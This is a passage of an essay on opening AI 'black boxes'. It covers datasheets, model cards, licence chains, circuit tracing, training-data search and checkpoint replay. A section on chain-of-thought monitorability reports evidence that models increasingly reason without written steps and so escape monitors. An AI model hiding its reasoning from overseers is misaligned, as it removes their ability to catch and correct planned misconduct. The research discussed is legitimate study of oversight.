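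In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) used public data to show how easily such a result can arise. They took 1,721 police mugshots and the same number of ordinary faces from another collection, and trained a simple classifier on 60 per cent of the images. It labelled the rest with 95.86 per cent accuracy. It also classified as criminal 63 per cent of 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected few or no criminals. The experiment shows that a high score on such data is no evidence that criminality is visible in the face, though it doesn't reveal what Wu and Zhang's network had learned.

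Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper of this kind if the photographs for each label come from entirely different sources. A reviewer could apply the rule without opening the model or seeing the photographs, as long as the paper says where they came from.

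## Do datasheets, model cards and other records keep a system open?

Bergstrom and West could challenge the face classifier because its makers had described where the photographs came from. Many datasets lack such a description, and since 2018 researchers have designed standard forms for writing one. The forms are a practical attempt to maintain what Latour called the reversibility of foldings. How well they work depends on what people write in them and whether anyone later reads them with a question in mind.

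### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper sets out more than fifty questions about a dataset, from why it was made to how it will be maintained. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because an awkward one may lead them to change their plans.

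Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the datasheet form, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for facts instead, such as whether people had consented and how those people could withdraw consent.

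To see how useful the answers are, suppose the imaginary hospital has used its pneumonia software for three years when intensive care doctors notice that it misses cases. Their patients are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so staff bring a portable scanner to the bed. An investigator goes back to the training data.

| Question to the dataset's creators | Answer on the datasheet | What the investigator has without it |
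|---|---|---|
| Is this a sample, and of what? | Adult chest X-rays from one hospital over three years | Dates and ages in the files, unless someone removed them for privacy |
| Where do the labels come from, and did you check them? | Majority vote of three radiologists, not checked against laboratory tests | A column of ones and zeros |
| Did you remove or alter anything? | Blurred images removed, most of them from portable scanners | No sign that the images existed |
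| Did you keep the raw data? | Yes, at full size, on a named server | A search through the hospital's archive |
| What should nobody use this for? | Children, and images from portable scanners | A guess |
| Whom can users contact, and is there a list of errors? | A named radiologist, and 40 corrected labels | Whoever still works there |

The datasheet's answer about blurred images points to the likely cause. Portable scanners take poorer pictures, so when the developer discarded the blurred ones, that removed most of the images of intensive care patients. Without a datasheet, the investigator could still discover this by comparing the training images with the archive, but would first have to think of checking for missing images.

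The answers in a datasheet could also be wrong. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and they didn't design it for tracking provenance or versions. Electronics datasheets are easier to check. An engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor using a test specified in international standards, but a reader who doubts that the patients consented would have to find the consent forms or the patients.

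A datasheet can be written years after the dataset was made, but only from the records that survive. Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews. They chose these largely because the creators had documented them so well that the answers were easy to find. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes datasheets for three older datasets, on people's incomes, credit and risk of reoffending, which fairness researchers use constantly. Writing datasheets for the many other datasets in the survey would have taken too long, so those got a shorter "data brief".

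### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion record of one or two pages for trained models. Its nine sections include the model's intended uses, test data, ethical considerations and results. The paper recommends breaking down the results by group and by condition, because an average can hide a failure in one of them.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. That might not matter for a photo album, but it would be a good reason not to use the model to measure how happy care home residents are. The card rules out that use anyway, because the labels describe faces and not feelings. They also list cameras and other instruments among the conditions worth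 testing. A card with separate results for portable scanners would have shown the hospital the problem before the software reached intensive care, as long as the test set had included images from those scanners.

A model card is much weaker as a record of how the model was made. Mitchell and colleagues concede that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide", because the data may be proprietary or confidential. Their second example, a card for a model that rates the toxicity of online comments, lists its training data as proprietary and gives only an outline. But the card also compares two versions of the model. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Without the card, a user of the later version might never learn about the earlier problem.

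Engineers who have to fix a model may need a different kind of record. In *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency*, Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2022) compare model cards to the manual that comes with a car, and propose "method cards" that would work like a repair manual. A method card covers a technique rather than a particular model, and lists its common failures with their probable causes and remedies. For example, a popular type of image network can have blind spots for small objects because of how it fills in the edges of a picture. Such a card would help the hospital's developer retrain the model, but it would contain nothing about what the hospital did with its blurred images.

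### Writing things down as they happen

Suppose that the radiologists changed their definition of a borderline case after the first 2,000 images. The datasheet has no question about changes of mind during labelling, and a developer who fills it in at the end may not know that there was one. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, would have people keep a separate record at each stage of the work, as they do in well-run software projects. Applied to the hospital, each of their five records lets someone answer a different question later:

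- The requirements specification sets out who needs the data and for what. Is the hospital now using it for something nobody intended?
- The design document gives the alternatives and the reasons for choosing between them. Did anyone consider laboratory tests in place of radiologists' readings?
- The implementation diary covers what happened during collection and labelling. When did the definition of a borderline case change, and why?
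- The testing report lists the checks and their results. Did anyone look for kinds of patient who were missing?
- The maintenance plan names the people who will correct errors. Where does a doctor report a wrong label?

Hutchinson and colleagues think the diary is most useful for recording why people did things, since computers often record what people did but not why. They give each record an owner, and the roles they list include labellers and "data contesters", who challenge what is in the dataset.

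They also offer a reason why such records are rare. Citing Latour, they observe that a dataset quickly becomes a black box after its release. Researchers then compete to build better algorithms and use the dataset as a fixed measure to compare them, so they write at length about the algorithms and see little need to explain the data. Poor documentation makes work on data look unimportant, which discourages people from documenting it. Maintenance suffers most because it is easier to find money for making something new. They conclude that people should not create a dataset if they lack the money to maintain it and leaving it unmaintained would be too risky.

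In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues went further and argued for documenting how people produce data, not only the resulting dataset, and for designing the records around data workers' needs. They had spent two and a half years with workers at two companies, in Bulgaria and Argentina, that collect and label data for clients elsewhere, and had held 33 interviews and five design workshops. The argument fits the hospital, since its radiologists know more than their labels show. It would be harder to put into practice at a labelling company. A worker whose job depends on a client may hesitate to write down that the client's instructions made no sense, and someone has to pay for the time workers spend keeping a diary.

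One-time forms and continuing processes differ less in theory than in practice. Gebru and colleagues ask for answers at every stage and a new datasheet with every new version. According to Adkins and colleagues, the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations, treats documentation as both a document and a process. Rogers and Crisan (2023) set a stricter standard in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*. They call a product of data work traceable only if people can tell what it is, how and when it arose, and how it has changed since. If someone corrects a label after a dataset's release without updating the datasheet, the datasheet fails the last condition.

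Developers could save time by having a language model write the records. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes one such attempt, and *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing them. Gebru and colleagues opposed automation from the start because they wanted creators to reflect on what they were doing. They were right about the reasons for creators' choices, since software cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Automation is better suited to measurements. For example, a program will log the energy used in training more reliably than an engineer who has to record it at the end of a project.

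### What researchers report about their labels

Before these forms were widely used, Geiger and colleagues checked how much researchers were already reporting about how their data was labelled. They looked at papers that train a model to classify Twitter posts, for example by whether a post is hateful or which side it takes in an argument. They gathered a pool of 494 papers through a keyword search of arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers, and added 29 from Scopus, a database of published research.

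They treated the audit as a labelling project of its own. Each week five students independently answered the same questions about a new batch of papers, then met to settle their disagreements. After 164 papers, at least two team members went through every paper again with revised instructions. On average, all the labellers gave the same answer 67 per cent of the time in the first round and 85 per cent in the second. The figures show how hard it can be to work out from a paper what its authors did.

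Of the 164 papers, 74 used labels that people had made specially for the project.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 56 of 74 | 76% |
| How many people labelled | 41 of 74 | 55% |
| Instructions with definitions or examples | 32 of 74 | 43% |
| Any interactive training of the labellers | 11 of 74 | 15% |
| That several people labelled the same items | 37 of 74 | 50% |
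| How often those people agreed | 26 of those 37 | 70% |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 of 74 | 11% |
| What online pieceworkers earned | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Almost a quarter of the papers did not say who had decided the correct labels. The figure for agreement looks better than it is, because only about a third of all 74 papers reported a measure of agreement. Geiger and colleagues worry less about the low figure for training, since many labelling tasks need no training.

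An omission from a paper doesn't prove that the researchers skipped the step. Journals limit length, and authors who describe a messy process give reviewers more to criticise. Papers about Twitter may not be typical, and medical researchers, who have strict reporting rules for clinical trials, might do better. The papers in the sample fell roughly into two groups, one that reported a good deal about its labels and one that reported very little. Many teams managed to report this information without a standard form, so the difficulty of reporting it can hardly be the whole explanation for the omissions.

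### What people publish on a model hub

Developers now often get models and datasets from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts millions of them. Its pages have space for a "card", for which it supplies templates. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as of October 2022. Fewer than half of its 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90 per cent of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74 per cent included something on training, 17 per cent on limitations and 15 per cent on evaluation. Only 2 per cent mentioned environmental impact, and most of those passages came word for word from an automatic tool's template.

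Datasets showed a similar pattern. In March 2023, 31 per cent of 24,065 datasets had a card with any content, according to Yang, Liang and Zou's *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the hundred most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 8 per cent of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Just 2 per cent of the text in the popular cards dealt with bias, social impact and other limitations, while most of it described the data and how the files were organised. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 18 per cent of a sample of 321 dataset cards identified the people or places the data came from.

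Machine-readable records had not improved much by 2026. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a public tool to list the ingredients of each of 97,940 models with more than a hundred downloads. The required entries, such as a serial number and a version, were always complete, but the part that corresponds to the model card was on average only 20 per cent complete. Nearly three-quarters of the models had a licence and 39 per cent named a dataset. The tool found a description for practically every model, but only 211 descriptions were more than a placeholder. Some of these gaps may exist because the tool can miss what a developer has explained in ordinary prose, but an investigator with a thousand models to check would depend on tools like it.

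Technical details were better documented in a smaller sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of 100 model cards covered the model's design, test results and computing needs, while about 20 per cent dealt with interpretability. Developers seem to record what other developers need to run a model but leave out much of what someone would need to question it.

### Following a licence back

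A licence states what people may do with a dataset or model, and it often requires them to pass on its maker's name. If everyone complied, these names would form a chain from an application back to its data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to follow that chain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

The researchers started with about 152,000 models that at least one Hugging Face user had "liked", and the earlier models these came from. They could connect only about 40,000 to any dataset. Almost a fifth of the 12,514 dataset names on the model cards could not be traced to a dataset. For the rest, the researchers looked for software that used the models, and found 124,278 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application.

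In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label, meaning a licence that allows almost any use as long as its text and the copyright notice stay with the work. Yet 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the licence text, and only 2.3 per cent of the datasets had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a dataset had both, 28 per cent of the models trained on it passed the notice on, and 6 per cent of applications did the same for a model. Those percentages rest on few cases, because only about two dozen datasets had both. Among the applications, 74 per cent met both conditions for their own code, so programmers commonly include the licence text and notice, while people who publish data and models mostly do not.

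Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing". A user sees a familiar label and assumes that the legal question is settled, although the text that grants the permission is missing. They also cite the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where datasets come from. The group found permissive labels that contradicted the terms of the original sources. For someone trying to reopen a system, the missing names matter as much as the legal risk, because an investigator who starts from an application with no notice has to guess which dataset to look at.

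### What the largest developers disclose

Companies that build the biggest models have more staff to write documentation, but also more reasons to withhold information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began in 2023, scores such companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. That edition had new, more demanding questions and included some companies for the first time, so the fall doesn't show that every company had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can answer the questions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and the effects of their models on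 the world.

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that has released a new general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template requires the names of large public datasets and general information about licensed data, users' data, and text or images generated by other models. For material from the web, the company must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount it took from each, though smaller companies can list fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement only since August 2026.

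The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, and the Act asks for it to be broad rather than technically detailed. A national newspaper could learn from it that a company had copied heavily from its website, but not which articles were copied. The owner of a small blog would probably find no mention of it. The investigator at the hospital couldn't use such a summary to explain a particular mistake, because it describes what went into the model but not what the company filtered out or how people rated the model's answers.

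### Does seeing lead to accountability?

More complete records might still change little. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it can expose vulnerable people to harm. An organisation can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Even a careful reader may see the inside of a system without understanding it. A record also describes a system at one moment, while the system keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the inside of the software, which is close to Latour's advice.

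Supporters of documentation accept much of this. Crawford herself co-wrote *Datasheets for Datasets*, from the same year. Mitchell and colleagues call model cards one tool among many, to be used alongside outside audits and better ways for users to complain. Hutchinson and colleagues give the fullest reply, although they are not answering Ananny and Crawford directly. They divide accountability into three phases: someone provides information, others discuss it and ask for more, and then there are consequences. Records serve the first phase, which they repeatedly describe as necessary but not sufficient.

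The reply is partly convincing. Bergstrom and West seriously damaged the face classifier's claims without having any power over its makers. But they were professors with a public platform, and a patient with a datasheet is in a weaker position. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues did list those people among the intended readers, and hoped they could use a card to seek a remedy. To be useful for that purpose, a card would need to include at least where to complain and what the organisation would then have to do.

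### Can a record close the box?

Datasheets for electronic components exist so that engineers can use the components without opening them. An engineer reads that a capacitor tolerates a certain voltage and puts it in the circuit without investigating further. Gebru and colleagues modelled their datasheets for datasets on these documents, and so adopted an instrument of blackboxing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends datasheets partly so that the next user does not have to reconstruct earlier decisions. This is a sensible aim, and an honest summary gives users a better reason for trust than habit does.

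People may treat the existence of a record as evidence that nothing is wrong. Jewitt and colleagues found this with licence labels, which reassure users about permissions that may not hold. An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests something similar for model cards. A member of their team spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately over the next three weeks. The cards may have helped users see that a model suited them, or a long card may have looked professional. The experiment did not measure whether anyone read the section on limitations or decided against a model because of it.

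Geiger and colleagues worry about checklists for the same reason. Some papers in their audit left out a detail that was crucial to the study but would have made no sense on a general form. They suggest asking whether a reader could repeat the labelling with similar people and enough resources. A few frank pages in an appendix can make that possible even when a completed form does not.

The soil scientists' notebook at Boa Vista was useful because its numbers led to bags and holes that someone could inspect. The equivalent entries on a datasheet are the location of the raw data, the name of a person to ask and the list of known errors. These are also the most likely to go out of date, as servers close and people change jobs. To find out whether a dataset is still open to question, a reader could start by writing to the contact listed on its datasheet.

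## How far can a trained model be opened?

An investigator can use a datasheet to trace the data back to the radiologists and their X-rays, but finding out why the hospital's software gave one patient a score of 0.87 requires examining the trained model. Nobody assigned functions to the model's weights, so there is no list of what each one does, and researchers have had to develop other methods of examining it. Some of these methods now work on large language models, though each depends on tools or records that also need checking.

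### What a reader of the weights can know

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used.

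A system can have one kind of transparency without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to calculate, and two standard software packages could do it. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed, so they had known the function but not how the code carried it out. Run transparency matters for balloon-borne telescopes because cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

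Creel accepts that, at least for smaller networks, tracing a score such as 0.87 through the weights is a way of knowing how the code carries out the learned rule. Since the reader has the input, the trace also provides part of run transparency. But it doesn't provide functional transparency, because the reader still has no rule that anyone could state. The developer knows how the training algorithm adjusts weights, but that is a different rule from the one the network has learned.

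Engineers at Google started with an image of random noise and repeatedly altered it to make a network more likely to label it "dumbbell". The finished pictures contained dumbbells with forearms attached, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell on its own. The experiment exposed a feature of the training data, which is why Creel classes it as run transparency, but it did not explain the network's calculations. Creel also notes that the engineers had to decide that the arms were a mistake. People make dumbbells to lift them, and nothing in the weights determines whether an arm belongs to the concept.

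### From internal activity to circuits

Researchers who want functional transparency try to break a model's calculations into parts that people can recognise. A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer computes a new list from the last. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to express the same activity as a few active "features" from a very large set. One feature might be active when the text is about Texas.

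*Circuit Tracing*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how to link such features into a diagram of one computation:

1. Train the transcoder. It receives the same input as certain blocks of the original model, and training penalises any difference between its output and theirs. A limit on the number of active features favours ones that people can interpret.
2. Put it in place of those blocks and run a prompt. The researchers hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an "error" term.
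3. Calculate how strongly each active feature directly affects the later ones. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the model's output.
4. Remove the weakest connections. For each remaining feature, look at the texts that activate it most, and give it a name.
5. Suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

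In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried this on a Claude model by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts and had not memorised the answer to the whole question.

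The same researchers said they gained a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the others were less rewarding is that the graph takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain why the model connected one word with another, which for many prompts is the main thing anyone would want to know.

Error terms, which nobody can interpret, are another limitation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested an improved transcoder on 100 prompts. For the average point in a graph, 90.2 per cent of the incoming influence came from features or input words, and the rest came from error terms. But only 61.7 per cent of the influence travelled from prompt to output without passing through an error term. Losses accumulate along a path, so if each step keeps 90.2 per cent, about 40 per cent is lost after five steps. On both measures, the transcoder scored best of the four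 designs compared.

### Who checks the transcoder?

When Latour's sceptic doubted the endorphin result, the professor kept referring him to other instruments, each of which was also a black box. Circuit tracing has the same problem, because the transcoder is also a trained network whose weights nobody designed. If its features are misleading, the graph built from them will be too.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the model with the transcoder in place can reproduce the original's activity exactly, but only for a particular prompt and with frozen attention patterns and error corrections. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise notes that the two behave identically "but only on the given input", since the researchers calculate new error terms for every input. Those terms by definition make up whatever difference there is, so even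 a useless transcoder would match the original perfectly, with nearly everything in the error terms.

A better check is to use the tool on a mechanism that researchers already understand. The interpretability company Goodfire does this in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, where it trains transcoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1732 by giving a later year. In 2023, other researchers used different methods to identify the parts of the model that do this, so Goodfire can compare its graphs with their findings, much as Boulet held soil behind a page of the colour book. A tool that fails this test is hardly worth trying elsewhere, though one that passes might still fail on a larger, unfamiliar mechanism.

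Researchers can also do without the transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons. It leaves the model's normal calculation intact and simplifies only the backward calculation that measures how much each neuron contributed. Its software then groups the neurons and writes a description of each group. Using neurons directly removes the doubt about the features, but someone still has to check the descriptions.

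The strongest check is the last step of circuit tracing, in which researchers change something in the original model. Like Robert Wood's removal of the prism from Blondlot's apparatus, this tests a definite prediction. If suppressing the Texas features had left the answer unchanged, the graph would have been wrong. Each test covers only the features researchers thought to change and the prompts they tried. It also requires the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish for Claude, so an outside sceptic can repeat the procedure on an open model but not on the one in the Dallas study.

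### From an answer to the training text

An attribution graph may show that a Texas feature led to "Austin", but not which training texts the feature came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for those texts. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of the three models the tool supports, the data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text.

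The tool searches for exact matches between a model's answer and the training data:

1. It finds every passage of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data. A passage may not run across sentences, and the tool keeps only the longest version of each match.
2. It ranks the passages by how unusual they are, which it estimates by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens. The number it keeps is 5 per cent of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens yields 23 passages.
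3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It puts the documents in order of relevance, using a standard search-engine formula that compares their words with those of the question and answer.

The search is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged 4.46 seconds. It ran on a server without the specialised chips used to train models, though the index needed very large, fast disks.

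A user who doubts OLMo's statement about when Seattle's Space Needle was built can open a matching page and judge whether the source is reliable. In another example, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem. One line of its working, which calculates the 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the data from a late stage of training.

That match does not show that the model copied the line or would have failed without the document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. A common phrase may appear on thousands of pages, none of which mattered much by itself. A document can also matter without sharing any long phrase with the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. Each new name interrupts an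 exact match. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a rival tool did.

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how a model's penalty on a test example would change if the developer removed one training example and trained again:

change in *L*(test) ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *z* is the one removed. The list *g* contains the rates at which the penalty on an example changes with each weight, and the table *H* shows how those rates change as the weights change. A large positive result means the model would do worse on the test example without *z*.

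For the hospital, this could identify the X-rays that contributed most to a doubtful score. But the model has five million weights, so the full table would have 25 trillion entries, and researchers use approximations instead. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where no small change to the weights would help, which is often untrue of large networks. The developer could check a few results by removing an X-ray and training again, but training involves chance, so two runs on identical data might differ by more than the effect of removing one X-ray. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation to use at all for models trained on trillions of tokens.

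### Replaying the training

Training leaves no fixed record of what each example contributed, so the best evidence about it comes from repeating part of it. That requires the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Dolma* (2024) released a corpus of three trillion tokens and a small model trained on it, OLMo-1B. The Allen Institute later published OLMo 2 with its data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints.

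Checkpoints are a partial log of training, with copies of the model's weights saved at intervals instead of after every update. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes. A thousand copies take up 64 terabytes, which a university can store.

In 2023 the non-profit research group EleutherAI showed what outsiders can do with such material. It released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, along with the exact order of the training data. Its researchers resumed training from a checkpoint near the end, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. The new models showed less gender bias on standard tests than the originals. Because the two versions were identical up to that checkpoint, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns, which they could not have done with a word-for-word search or an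 attribution graph.

The computation required limits how much of a model's training anyone can replay. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass of 4.6 trillion tokens through a model with 32 billion weights needs about 9 × 10²³ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 70 years. Replaying only the last 1 per cent would take 256 such chips a day, which is within reach of a well-funded laboratory.

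Most companies that build the leading models don't release their training data. Outsiders can download the weights of many models and study their features, but without the training data they can't trace an answer back to its sources or test how different data would have changed the model.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than the model's weights. An overseer who sees the model planning to cheat can step in before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use this opportunity to monitor models, but calls it imperfect and possibly fragile.

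A model's chain of thought helps only if the important steps appear in it. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. The evidence was less encouraging by the end of the year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models can do more reasoning without written steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over the written steps, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as imperfect but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring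 as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from the institute's mathematics tests. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six.

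A chain of thought is like a diary kept by someone building a dataset. It can reveal reasons that no other record contains, but the absence of a reason is weak evidence that it played no part. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one leading AI system typically reviews the actions and reasoning of another. This makes monitoring affordable, but somebody has to test the second model too.

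### An explanation that people keep up to date

Someone without the weights or a readable chain of thought can still look for regularities in a record of inputs and outputs, as the early cyberneticists did. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that such a record be kept throughout a model's life, along with a simpler model that agrees with everything in the record. They argue that developers, users and auditors now produce separate explanations of the same system. These may contradict one another, and people have to repeat the work whenever a similar question comes up.

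Müller and colleagues draw their proposal from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit everything people have observed but need not be true of what they can't observe. The proposal avoids the problem that many different circuits can produce the same behaviour, because they do not claim to have found the right circuit.

They demonstrate the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three age groups from seven measurements. Their "theory" of this network has five components:

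- The observation base records each animal's measurements and the network's answer. It also lists the measurements that mattered most to that answer according to LIME, a program that makes thousands of small changes to an input and watches the output.
- The hypothesis class fixes the form of explanation. Here it consists of "boxes", each giving a range for up to three measurements and the age group the network assigns to animals within it.
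- The algorithms build the boxes and revise them. If a new animal falls outside every relevant box, the program stretches one or adds another. If it falls into a box with the wrong age group, the program breaks up that box and reassigns its contents.
- The surrogate is the current set of boxes, which must agree with the network on every recorded case.
- The documentation explains all this well enough for an outsider to audit the theory or take over its upkeep.

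After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had 20 boxes, and only 187 animals (4.5 per cent) had required a revision. An auditor can trace any box back to the animals that shaped it and see when it changed, so a chain connects the explanation to its evidence, like the one the soil scientists maintained at Boa Vista.

But the boxes depend on the network more than they appear to. To place a new animal, someone must first run LIME to find out which measurements matter, and LIME works by querying the network thousands of times. The whole theory therefore depends on LIME, which must also be checked. Creel points out that the simple formula LIME fits to a network's answers is not how the network arrived at them. A theory that agrees with every past case may also fail on the next one. Müller and colleagues assume that the network never changes. If the hospital retrained its model for a new scanner, it would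 need a new theory, although it could reuse the old X-rays as test cases.

### Does understanding depend on seeing inside?

The abalone network was right about only 64 per cent of the animals set aside to test it. A perfect account of the network would reproduce all its mistakes and would not teach anyone how to tell an abalone's age. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues more generally that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

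Her first example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling made with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although every coin would have tolerated a mixed neighbourhood. Anyone can follow each move, but the moves don't show whether real cities became segregated this way. Researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live, and limited support for the model came only two decades later.

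Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the world | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture of a mole shows melanoma, a skin cancer | Strong, since doctors already diagnose partly by appearance | Why a particular mole needs attention |
| Which of 78 diseases a patient will develop, from medical records | Mixed, since the network partly picks up doctors' decisions to order tests | Which patterns deserve further study |
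| Whether a person is gay, from photographs on dating sites | Very weak, since grooming and choice of picture affect the result | Nothing reliable about the origins of sexual orientation |

The networks are equally opaque, so she concludes that the strength of the link explains why people can learn more from some than from others.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show whether opacity matters, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing that would require comparing two networks with equally good links, one of which people understood better. Sullivan also relies on opening the box to some extent. She says that developers can use maps of the most influential parts of an image to catch a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and that this is enough to make understanding possible.

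Her best case shows why such checks are necessary. Some of the people behind the melanoma network later reported that their software was more likely to call a mole malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so a ruler was a clue to the diagnosis even though it had nothing to do with the cancer itself. The medical evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma was still strong, but it did not apply to a network that was partly responding to rulers. Checking a model therefore requires evidence about what that particular model uses, as well as evidence about the field of medicine.

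That evidence doesn't always require access to the weights. Anyone who can run the model and already suspects that rulers affect its output can compare the results for pictures with and without one. Methods for inspecting a model's internals are most useful when nobody yet suspects a particular feature, as with the forearms on the dumbbells.

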